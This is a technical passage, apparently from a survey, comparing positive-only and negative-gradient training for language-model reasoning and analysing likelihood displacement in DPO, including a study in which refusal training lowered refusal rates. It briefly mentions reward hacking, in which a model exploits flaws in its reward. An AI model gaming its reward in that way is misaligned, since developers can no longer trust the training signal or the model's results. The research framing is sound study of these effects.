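Sampling can't reinforce behaviour that the model never produces. If the four-answer policy gave B with probability 0.001, 64 samples would include B only about 6% of the time, but one demonstration would raise B's logit by almost 1. Developers therefore often use supervised fine-tuning as a "cold start" before online reinforcement learning. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes this practice for research agents, with examples from stronger models or from the model being trained. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains computer-use agents with repeated supervised fine-tuning on verified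 action sequences, then uses reinforcement learning to improve them once fine-tuning plateaus. Some datasets also contain no bad answers, so training has none to make less likely.

Positive-only training is also stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes this to a bounded objective. A log-probability can't exceed 0, so a sum of log-probabilities with positive weights can't either. A negative weight on a stored answer removes this limit, because the objective keeps improving as that answer's log-probability falls towards minus infinity. Positive-only training also needs less memory. Dong and colleagues could load one model at a time, while PPO typically needs the policy, reference model, reward model and value network loaded together.

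### What the filter loses

Rejected answers take as much compute to generate as accepted ones. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight answers to each of 4,000 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rejection sampling would discard the 21,419 of those 32,000 answers that were wrong.

The discarded answers come mostly from hard prompts. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem in each round and got a correct one for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 problems. GRPO doesn't learn from a group of wrong answers either, but it weights partial success differently. If the model solves one problem once in eight attempts and another seven times, a filtered dataset contains one example of the first and seven of the second. GRPO gives the single success an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven successes +0.38, so the total positive weight is the same for both problems.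 Singh and colleagues reduced the imbalance in their filtered data by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

Some accepted answers are wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that when a check can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, rewarding every answer that passes adds noise and can encourage reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward. Even a reliable check of the final answer can miss bad reasoning. When Singh and colleagues gave their model the correct answer as a hint, it produced many more solutions that reached that answer through faulty steps.

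A model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a positive gradient on a good answer can also make similar bad answers more likely. Researchers have seen training on preferred answers make rejected answers more likely too.

### How far positive-only training gets

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT with methods that use negative gradients. They trained two models on prompts from about 860,000 mathematics problems, with 1,024 prompts per iteration and, for RAFT and GRPO, four answers per prompt. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's importance weights and clipping but still trains only on correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

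| Method | Negative gradient | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | not reported |
| REINFORCE, rewards ±1 | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then, its policy's entropy had fallen much faster than GRPO's, and Xiong and colleagues concluded that the policy no longer explored enough different solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved the later stages of training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* likewise found that training on correct answers alone raised Pass@1 but lowered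 Pass@k at large k.

Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE mainly to the prompts to which GRPO gives zero weight. With rewards of ±1 and no baseline, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four answers to a prompt when all four are wrong, without evidence about what should replace them. Removing these prompts improved REINFORCE more than removing the all-correct ones. REINFORCE with both kinds removed scored 56.4 and 28.5, about the same as GRPO. The zero-weight explanation fits poorly with their finding that subtracting each prompt's mean reward did not by itself raise REINFORCE's reward, since the subtraction also gives all-wrong groups zero weight.

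A newer comparison, Chaudhry's *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), found a much larger gap. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task with at most 100 prompts and preregistered the main hypotheses. RFT used 192 answers per prompt, all sampled once from the base model, with the best settings from a search over 27 training runs. GRPO used one untuned recipe.

| Training prompts | RFT accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
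|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Only those the base model sometimes solves | 66.9 | 77.8 |

The base model scored 67.3%, so RFT barely changed its accuracy. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On these, the base model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the mixed RFT dataset came from hard prompts.

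Three rounds of RFT with new samples each time closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the third set of prompts, although rerunning the evaluation on a different machine could shift scores by as much as 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points reflect the combined effect of negative gradients and GRPO's 300 rounds of fresh samples, higher learning rate and larger number of samples. Chaudhry sees no contradiction with Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT sampled from the current policy at every iteration and had far more prompts. The experiment shows that one batch of correct answers from the base model was not enough on this task.

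RIFT keeps the simplicity of RFT but also trains on the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues show that giving wrong answers a negative weight in the usual log-likelihood loss fails on stored data because the loss has no lower bound. The gradient on a wrong answer's logit stays near its full size however unlikely the answer becomes. RIFT therefore replaces log π(y) with π(y) for wrong answers, which multiplies their weight in the gradient by π(y). With their reward of −0.2 for wrong answers, C would have a weight of −0.05 at its starting probability of 0.25 and −0.002 once its probability had fallen to 0.01.

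In tests on four small models, RIFT's average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was roughly 2 to 11 points higher than RFT's. On a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions cut accuracy from 43.0% to 21.3% and RFT cut it to 37.9%, while RIFT raised it to 44.0%.

These results don't establish that the wrong answers caused the improvement. The published formula uses the probability of a whole answer, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for an answer of 300 tokens with an average token probability of 0.9. Unless the code applies the formula token by token, the negative term is negligible and RIFT is almost the same as RFT. Changing the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.8 moved average accuracy by less than a point. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it would also be expected if the term did very little. They also trained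 RIFT with one-fifth of RFT's learning rate, which may account for some of the gain. Running RFT at the lower rate would separate the two explanations.

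## What pushing down bad answers achieves

A negative gradient lowers the probability of a wrong answer but doesn't specify what should replace it. The softmax moves the lost probability mainly to answers that were already likely under the policy, so whether the update helps depends on how good those answers are.

### Which answers gain

In the four-answer example, a negative gradient on C raises A by more than C loses and slightly lowers B, the other good answer, because B's logit rises by less than the policy's average. For a small step that pushes down an answer c, another answer y gains probability only if

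π(y) > Σ π(k)² − π(c), summed over all answers k.

The right-hand side is 0.185 here, so A gains and B and D lose. The sum of squares cannot exceed the probability of the most likely answer, so if c is the most likely answer, the right-hand side is zero or negative and every other answer gains. The table compares three negative steps, the last on a policy with the probabilities of A and C swapped.

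| Wrong answer pushed down | A, B, C, D before | A, B, C, D after | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, at 0.25 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08, 0.09, 0.04 | 1.03 → 0.72 |
| D, at 0.05 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.71, 0.07, 0.21, 0.01 | 1.03 → 0.81 |
| C, at 0.60 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.36, 0.12, 0.45, 0.06 | 1.03 → 1.15 |

The first two rows fit Tajwar and colleagues' description of negative gradients as mode-seeking, but the third fits the opposite claim, that negative gradients preserve variety. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found the same split among tokens when they rescaled the advantages of the 20% of tokens with the highest or lowest probability. Heavier penalties on likely tokens in wrong answers raised the policy's entropy, while heavier penalties on unlikely ones lowered it. Repeated penalties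 on unlikely answers can do real damage by moving probability to the most likely answer, which is called the squeezing effect.

On-policy sampling limits that damage because the policy rarely samples an unlikely answer. If the four-answer policy trains only on its own wrong answers, C's logit changes by −0.175 on average at the first step. After ten steps of the average update, the policy is about (0.88, 0.06, 0.05, 0.02), and the average change in C's logit has shrunk to −0.04. Training on a stored copy of C would still lower C's logit by 0.95 each time. But on-policy sampling doesn't protect B, whose probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06.

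### Training on correct or wrong answers alone

The best-known evidence that negative gradients preserve variety comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, in which Zhu, Xia and colleagues split reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards into two objectives. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) trains only on correct answers, with weight +1, and negative sample reinforcement (NSR) trains only on wrong answers, with weight −1. Both sample from the current policy. For a single prompt, the losses are

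L_PSR = −Σ π(y), summed over correct answers

L_NSR = Σ π(y), summed over wrong answers.

The probabilities of correct and wrong answers add up to 1, so L_NSR = 1 + L_PSR. Their exact gradients are therefore equal, just as subtracting a baseline leaves REINFORCE's expected update unchanged. If the two methods produce different models, the difference must come from how training estimates and applies this gradient.

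Limited sampling is one such cause. Suppose the policy has learned to give only the good answers, A with probability 0.86 and B with probability 0.14. NSR then makes no more updates on this prompt. PSR keeps raising the probability of whichever answers it samples, and these updates cancel out only on average. A batch of eight samples contains no B about 30% of the time. When that happens, the update lowers B's probability, which makes B more likely to be missing from the next batch.

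The success rate also affects how noisy the gradient estimates are. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, PSR and NSR estimate the same gradient from different samples: PSR uses the share p that are correct, and NSR uses the share 1 − p that are wrong. When gradients from correct and wrong answers are of similar size, the variance of each estimate is roughly proportional to its share. NSR's estimate is therefore much less noisy than PSR's at p = 0.9 and much noisier at p = 0.1, so NSR should suit models that already solve most of their training problems.

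Zhu and colleagues tested such models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with 1,024 prompts per batch and eight answers per prompt. The table gives Pass@1 and Pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. Weighted-REINFORCE mixes the two objectives.

| Method | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
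|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

NSR never directly raised the probability of a sampled correct answer, but its Pass@1 on MATH came within a point of PPO's and GRPO's. It also preserved the untrained model's Pass@256. PSR fell behind the untrained model from four samples onwards on MATH and from eight on AMC23. NSR's lead over the untrained model on AIME at k = 256 is weaker evidence, because it amounts to two of the test's 30 problems.

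Entropy followed the same order. On held-out problems, NSR kept entropy close to its starting level throughout training, PSR reduced it quickly, and PPO and GRPO fell in between. PSR also produced more batches in which all eight answers to a prompt were correct, and on those prompts its updates add noise but no useful signal.

Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a long "thinking" passage, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off. NSR raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, about the same as the original model's 94.5% with thinking switched on. PSR did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that PSR reinforces the model's currently dominant behaviour, while NSR allows better behaviour the model already has to emerge. The gain therefore shows that NSR can bring out an existing ability, but it is little evidence of whether NSR can teach a new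 one.

### The gradient on each token

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with the gradient of a token's probability. When the policy samples token y in a wrong answer, the logits change in proportion to

−π(y) [1 − π(y)] for the sampled token

+π(y) π(v) for every other token v.

PSR has the same expressions with the signs reversed. In NSR, the factor 1 − π(y) makes the penalty small when the model gives a token a probability near 1. If a wrong answer contains an ordinary word with probability 0.99, NSR barely lowers that probability, so an error elsewhere in the answer does little damage to grammar and common phrasing. Among the other tokens, NSR favors those to which the model already gives higher probability.

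The factor π(y) would shrink the penalty on a sampled token as the token becomes less likely, but the training code replaces this probability with PPO's importance weight, which cancels the factor on the first step. An unlikely wrong token therefore receives nearly the full penalty whenever the policy samples it. The penalty shrinks only on average, because the policy samples the token less often, and this reduction depends on using on-policy samples.

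Weighted-REINFORCE multiplies the positive rewards by λ and leaves the negative rewards at −1. With λ = 0.1, it had the highest score on MATH for every k up to 64 and on AIME for every k except 1. In exact expectation, the positive-reward and negative-reward objectives have the same gradient, so λ would change only the step length. The improvement is therefore another effect of limited sampling and implementation.

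### Where negative-only training fails

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, and used only binary rewards. They also report that NSR's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps, while Weighted-REINFORCE's did not, and suggest that some positive reinforcement may be necessary for stability.

Tang and colleagues repeated the split between positive-only and negative-only training on three models and compared both with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses positive and negative answers together. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative-only training matched DAPO's Pass@32. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind of answer alone damaged performance. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward in the negative-only run fluctuated without steadily improving, and the model eventually produced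 garbled text. With positive-only training, the same model learned to guess answers without reasoning, then partly recovered.

The garbled text conflicts with the claim that NSR protects ordinary language. Each penalty on a near-certain token is small, but a long answer contains many such tokens and training repeats the penalty thousands of times. Tang and colleagues say the failure occurs because probability keeps moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

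They also measured how many short word sequences in each answer had never appeared earlier in training. Negative-only training produced the most and positive-only training the fewest. They interpret this as evidence that negatives help a model discover new ways of reasoning. Garbled text would also score highly, so this measure needs to be read together with accuracy.

### Finding the faulty step

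A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps, but a penalty on the whole solution makes those steps less likely too. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, before most of the work on verifiable rewards. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new mathematics problems with solutions, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them, and then sampled further solutions from the fine-tuned models.

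Training on a model's own correct solutions was about as effective as doubling the number of synthetic problems. However, some of those solutions reached the right answer despite irrelevant or incorrect steps. With more solutions per problem, the model learned those steps too, and its accuracy could stop improving or even fall.

Standard DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions did not fix this. Its performance largely levelled off as the number of problems grew. Setlur and colleagues then changed which part of the wrong solution DPO penalised:

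1. Sample a complete wrong solution from the fine-tuned model.
2. From each intermediate step, sample several completions and check their final answers.
3. Find the "first pit", the first step from which the completions typically fail.
4. Cut the solution off after that step and use it as the rejected answer, with the original correct solution as the preferred one.

Suppose completions succeed 60% of the time after the first step, 55% after the second and 5% after the third. The third step, where the success rate drops sharply, is the pit. A step's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success, so the third step has an advantage of −0.50, compared with −0.05 for the second. Setlur and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. A step that appears in correct solutions by accident has an advantage near zero,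 so the model can unlearn it.

The per-step method performed as well as training on eight times as much positive synthetic data. This is a modest gain because positive data had strongly diminishing returns. Error fell roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and as D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the size of the dataset. At those rates, eight times the data reduces error by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also needs extra sampling to locate each pit.

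### Plausible errors and obvious ones

The softmax example suggests that likely errors make better negatives than unlikely ones. Pushing down C once raises the total probability of good answers from 0.70 to 0.88, while pushing down D raises it only to 0.78. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found a similar difference in trained models, where plausible but incorrect answers were far more effective than other negatives. During one critical phase of training, though not over training as a whole, an additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one.

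In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to produce convincing errors, rewarding it most for well-formatted wrong answers that a reward model and a language-model judge rated highly. In one example, the reward model scored one of these errors at +3.34, the correct solution at +3.21 and an ordinary wrong answer at −3.13.

Di and colleagues ran DPO on models that had already gone through GRPO, using these errors as the rejected answers and the target model's own correct answers as the preferred ones. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks improved for all three models tested, by about 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using ordinary wrong answers sampled from the target model did not improve all three. The plausibility of the manufactured errors may not fully explain the gain, since they came from a different model and DPO could also have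 learned to recognise its style.

Penalizing plausible errors is also risky because a near-miss shares most of its steps with a correct solution. Penalizing the shared steps can make the correct solution less likely too, a form of likelihood displacement. Setlur and colleagues reduced this risk by cutting off the wrong answer at the pit. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead select individual tokens to penalize, without needing correct answers.

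Their method asks the model to write an instruction that would make it reason badly on a given problem, such as an instruction to be careless. For each token that the model samples under normal conditions, it then computes

gate = max(0, probability with the bad instruction − probability without it).

Pei and colleagues penalize only tokens that the bad instruction makes more likely, so most ordinary words are not penalized. They also had to replace the standard "unlikelihood" loss, −log(1 − π), because its gradient on the token's logit has size π and is therefore largest for the most probable tokens. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient has size 0.99, compared with 0.01 if the loss were log π. The gradient of their bounded loss, 1/(2 − π), shrinks to zero at both very high and very low probabilities.

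Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points on average over seven benchmarks after training on MATH problems without their answers. These scores are with thinking switched off, so some of the gain may come from reasoning that the models could already do in thinking mode, as with Zhu and colleagues' Qwen3-4B.

### How much weight negatives should have

GRPO often gives positive and negative answers equal total weight, but this doesn't make them equally influential. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) computed separate gradients from the positive and negative answers and compared each with the full GRPO gradient. For each weight matrix, it measured the average angle between the 128 strongest directions of the two gradients being compared.

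| Part of the gradient | Size relative to the full gradient | Average angle to the full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantages | 122% | 40.5° |
| Negative advantages | 92% | 28.0° |

The paper concludes that correcting errors largely determines the direction of the update. The angles show only that the negative part is closer in direction to the total than the positive part is, not that this direction is better. For any one prompt, the exact on-policy averages of the two parts point in the same direction, as those of PSR and NSR do. Differences between the angles must therefore come from sampling noise, clipping, length normalisation or the mixture of prompts.

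Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, varied the balance directly. Let p be the share of correct answers to a prompt, and let w_S and w_F be the sizes of the weights on successes and failures. The update is then

m_S × (average gradient of successes) − m_F × (average gradient of failures),

where m_S = w_S p and m_F = w_F (1 − p). They call these quantities the positive and negative gradient mass. With rewards of 1 and 0 and the group mean as baseline, both masses equal p(1 − p), or 0.21 in the four-answer example. Weighted-REINFORCE has masses of 0.1p and 1 − p. At a success rate of 60%, its negative mass is nearly seven times its positive mass, but the two become equal at a success rate of about 91%.

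Decugis and colleagues kept the positive mass fixed and divided the negative mass by a constant δ. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Setting δ above 1, which favours successes, made entropy collapse. As printed, their formula for the change in entropy gives extra positive mass the opposite effect, so the evidence for this result comes from the training runs.

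A bias towards failures (δ below 1) kept entropy high and produced fast early progress, but reward and Pass@100 later fell and ordinary GRPO caught up. Decugis and colleagues traced the decline to the model's weights. In the failure-biased runs, between 78% and 96% of the change in the output layer lay along a single direction, compared with roughly 60% in balanced runs. Correct programs resemble one another, but wrong ones fail in many unrelated ways, so most of the corrections for them cancel when training adds them up. What remains is mainly the correction they share, which is to suppress tokens that are not code. The policy then keeps moving in that one direction and learns little else.

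Zhu and colleagues attributed NSR's strong Pass@k to high entropy, but in Decugis and colleagues' runs entropy did not correlate with Pass@100. Entropy can stay high because the model retains several valid solutions or because it spreads probability over useless ones. The length of training may explain part of the conflict, since NSR also declined in Zhu and colleagues' longer runs.

Recommendations on timing differ too. Zhu and colleagues propose negative-only training as a possible warm-up before standard reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results with twice as much weight on negatives as on positives. Early in training, they also give extra weight to high-probability wrong tokens and low-probability correct ones, then phase it out because training collapsed when they kept it too long. Decugis and colleagues' method, FADE, instead begins with equal positive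 and negative masses and extra weight on hard problems. It increases the negative mass, by up to 3.3 times, only once entropy falls below half its initial level. Models reached their best Pass@1 earlier with FADE than with the best fixed weighting, by 20,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 for the larger one. Removing the adjustable negative weight brought back the entropy collapse, and removing the emphasis on hard problems reduced variety.

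Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *EAPO* (2026) applies a related idea to open-ended question answering, weighting positive samples according to the ratio of current to initial entropy. Without a reliable check, whether training raises or lowers an answer's probability often depends on how the answer compares with the rest of its batch, so a negative gradient may push down an acceptable answer merely because the others scored higher.

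## When pushing down bad answers harms good ones

A negative gradient on an unlikely answer can move far more probability than that answer had. In the four-answer example, one negative step on D removes 0.04 of its 0.05 probability but adds 0.11 to A. The rest of A's gain comes from C and from B, a good answer that loses more than a quarter of its probability. Two more steps on D bring A to 0.90 and B to 0.02, although D had only about 0.01 left after the first step.

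This outcome is tolerable only because A is good. If A and C swapped starting probabilities, the same step on D would raise the probability of the bad answer C from 0.60 to 0.71 and cut the combined probability of the good answers from 0.35 to 0.28.

Pushing down bad answers can also make the preferred answers less likely. Several groups noticed in 2024 that this often happens with DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

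### What a margin loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends on the preferred and rejected answers only through Δ, the gap between their log-ratios to the reference model. Suppose B is the preferred answer, D is the rejected one, and β = 1. At the start, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If B's probability then falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and D's falls from 0.05 to 0.005, Δ rises to 1.61 and the loss drops to 0.18, even though the preferred answer is now half as likely. The loss is the same whether the 0.095 of probability that B and D lost goes to the good answer A or the bad answer C.

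In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed that the probabilities of both answers in a pair often move together. They trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries both ended higher in one run with Mistral 7B and both ended lower in a run with Llama-3 8B. The margin between them grew in both runs. The first outcome can matter too, because a developer who wants a model to stop giving dangerous answers gains little from a wider margin if those answers have become more likely.

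The DPO loss allows the preferred answer's probability to fall, but this does not explain why gradient descent lowers it. DPO's gradient on the preferred answer pushes that probability up, so something else must outweigh this push.

### The squeezing effect

One possible cause is the behaviour of D in the example. Ren and Sutherland analysed it in 2024 for a linear model with single-token answers and called it the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an unlikely answer, most of the freed probability goes to whichever answer is already the most likely. They suggested that this causes likelihood displacement, since a preferred answer that is not the most likely one would lose probability along with the rejected answer.

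Razin and colleagues proved that the squeezing effect cannot be the cause in that setting. The model there has a fixed vector h, its internal representation of the prompt, and a trainable vector for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with h. The gradient of log π(y) with respect to the token vectors is then the familiar softmax expression multiplied by h. When DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the preferred answer's, the softmax terms cancel, which leaves +h for the preferred token w and −h for the rejected token l. The resulting change in the preferred answer's log-probability is proportional to

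[1 − π(w) + π(l)] × ‖h‖².

Neither factor can be negative, so the preferred answer never becomes less likely.

The four-answer example has the same structure, with ‖h‖² equal to 1. For B preferred over D, the formula gives 0.95. The positive gradient on B contributes +1.235 and the negative gradient on D contributes −0.285. The squeezing effect therefore does pull B down, but the positive gradient is more than four times as strong.

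The proof requires equal weights on the two answers, as in DPO. If the weight on D were more than about 4.3 times the weight on B, B's probability would fall. When training uses only wrong answers, there is no positive gradient to offset the squeeze. The proof also covers only the preferred answer. If the pair is A over D and both weights are 1, one step halves the probability of B, a good answer outside the pair, from 0.10 to 0.05.

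### Gradient entanglement

In a real network, almost every parameter affects both answers. Yuan and colleagues worked out what this implies for a small DPO step. Write g_w for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g_l for that of the rejected answer. Up to a common positive factor, the changes are

preferred answer: ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

rejected answer: ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²

where ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions. They call this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". It leads to three possible outcomes.

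| Inner product of the two gradients | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| smaller than both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| between ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖² | falls | falls further |
| between ‖g_l‖² and ‖g_w‖² | rises | rises less |

Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is 1.2, so the preferred answer changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −2.8. The margin still grows by 2.6. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the longer gradient, which would explain why both answers fall more often than both rise.

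These formulas are a first-order calculation that holds for any network. Any explanation of why the preferred answer is displaced, including the squeezing effect, therefore has to show how the inner product becomes large. If every answer has an independent logit, the inner product is always smaller than both squared lengths, so the displacement has to come from shared parameters.

Yuan and colleagues traced the large inner products to tokens that the two answers share. Suppose the correct answer is "Positive sentiment" and the incorrect one is "Negative sentiment". At the first word, the two gradients oppose each other, and DPO raises "Positive" and lowers "Negative" as intended. The second word is the same in both answers, so DPO pushes it up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". If the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward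 push on its logit is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. If the model represents the two contexts so similarly that each push applies in both, the net effect is −0.1, and the correct answer loses probability on "sentiment". Their proof assumes that shared words are more likely after the correct word than after the incorrect one, as they are here. The correct answer loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

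An experiment with GPT-2 small was consistent with this explanation. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both answers were followed by the same ending, the correct answer became less likely, and its probability fell further with a long ending than with a short one. The two answers' gradients pointed in opposing directions on the contrasting words but were almost identical on some of the shared words.

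However, the measured inner products in the runs with shared endings never exceeded the threshold at which the formulas predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The experiment supports the link between shared words and displacement but does not confirm the threshold.

### Similar representations

Razin and colleagues removed shared words by using single-token answers to prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

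| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", also "yes" and "Yeah" |
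| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The displacement was mostly benign when the two tokens had opposite meanings, because probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. When the tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability moved to the opposite answer. For example, training a model to output "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

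The explanation is that training a real network also changes the vector h, which the linear analysis held fixed. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and every token's logit changes according to how well its own vector aligns with that difference. Suppose a toy model has two dimensions, agreement and emphasis, in which "Yes" is (2, 0), "No" is (−2, 0) and "Never" is (−3, 1). If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (1, −1). Adding this difference to h lowers the logit of "Never" by 4 and the logit of "No" by 2, but raises the logit of "Yes" by 2. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the subtraction cancels the disagreement they share, and the remaining direction favours "Yes".

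The update to the token vectors always favours the preferred token, as in the linear proof. Displacement occurs when the change in h outweighs this effect.

These experiments distinguish fairly well between the explanations. In every row of the table, the preferred token began with more than half the probability. Under the squeezing effect, penalizing one token should make the most likely token more probable, so penalizing "Never" should have raised the probability of "No" above its initial 0.85. Instead, it fell to 0.01. A shared ending can't be responsible either, because each answer was a single token. Tajwar and colleagues had attributed displacement partly to limited model capacity and to competition among many training examples. Neither applies to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example, though Razin and colleagues show that adding examples can make displacement worse.

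Yuan and colleagues also prove that for single-token answers the preferred token always gains, assuming a fixed h. The two papers therefore agree on the theory, but their experimental results differ, with "Positive" rising in GPT-2 small and "Yes" falling in three larger models. The different models and tasks may explain this, but neither paper isolates their effect.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the same analysis, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model produces one hidden vector for each position in an answer. Let P be the sum of these vectors for the preferred answer and N the sum for the rejected one. Then

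CHES = ⟨P, N⟩ − ‖P‖².

This score has the same form as the entanglement condition, but uses hidden vectors in place of full gradients, so computing it doesn't require backpropagation. The exact expression weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The score simplifies this by setting every coefficient to 1, because most were positive in the models checked.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Higher-scoring groups always produced larger falls in the preferred answers' log-probability, and the lowest-scoring groups produced increases. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. So although shared wording can make representations similar, it does not reliably predict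 their similarity in ordinary data.

### Training a model to refuse

Displacement is most worrying where developers use preference training for safety. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, they sampled two answers from the model itself. They used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not, and treated refusals as preferred. If both answers had the same label, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

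On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often involves a compromise with helpfulness, but these models were trained only to refuse, so that compromise does not explain why training made them comply more often.

Refusal rates fell because of how the pairs were composed. Since the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on such a pair, like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", widens the gap between two ways of refusing and moves probability to answers that do not refuse. Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, reduced refusal rates as much as training on the full dataset did.

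Sampling both answers from the model being trained did not prevent the damage and probably contributed to it, because one model tends to give similar answers to the same prompt. When Razin and colleagues used human-labeled reference answers from a varied set of models, the preferred answers became more likely and refusal rates did not fall.

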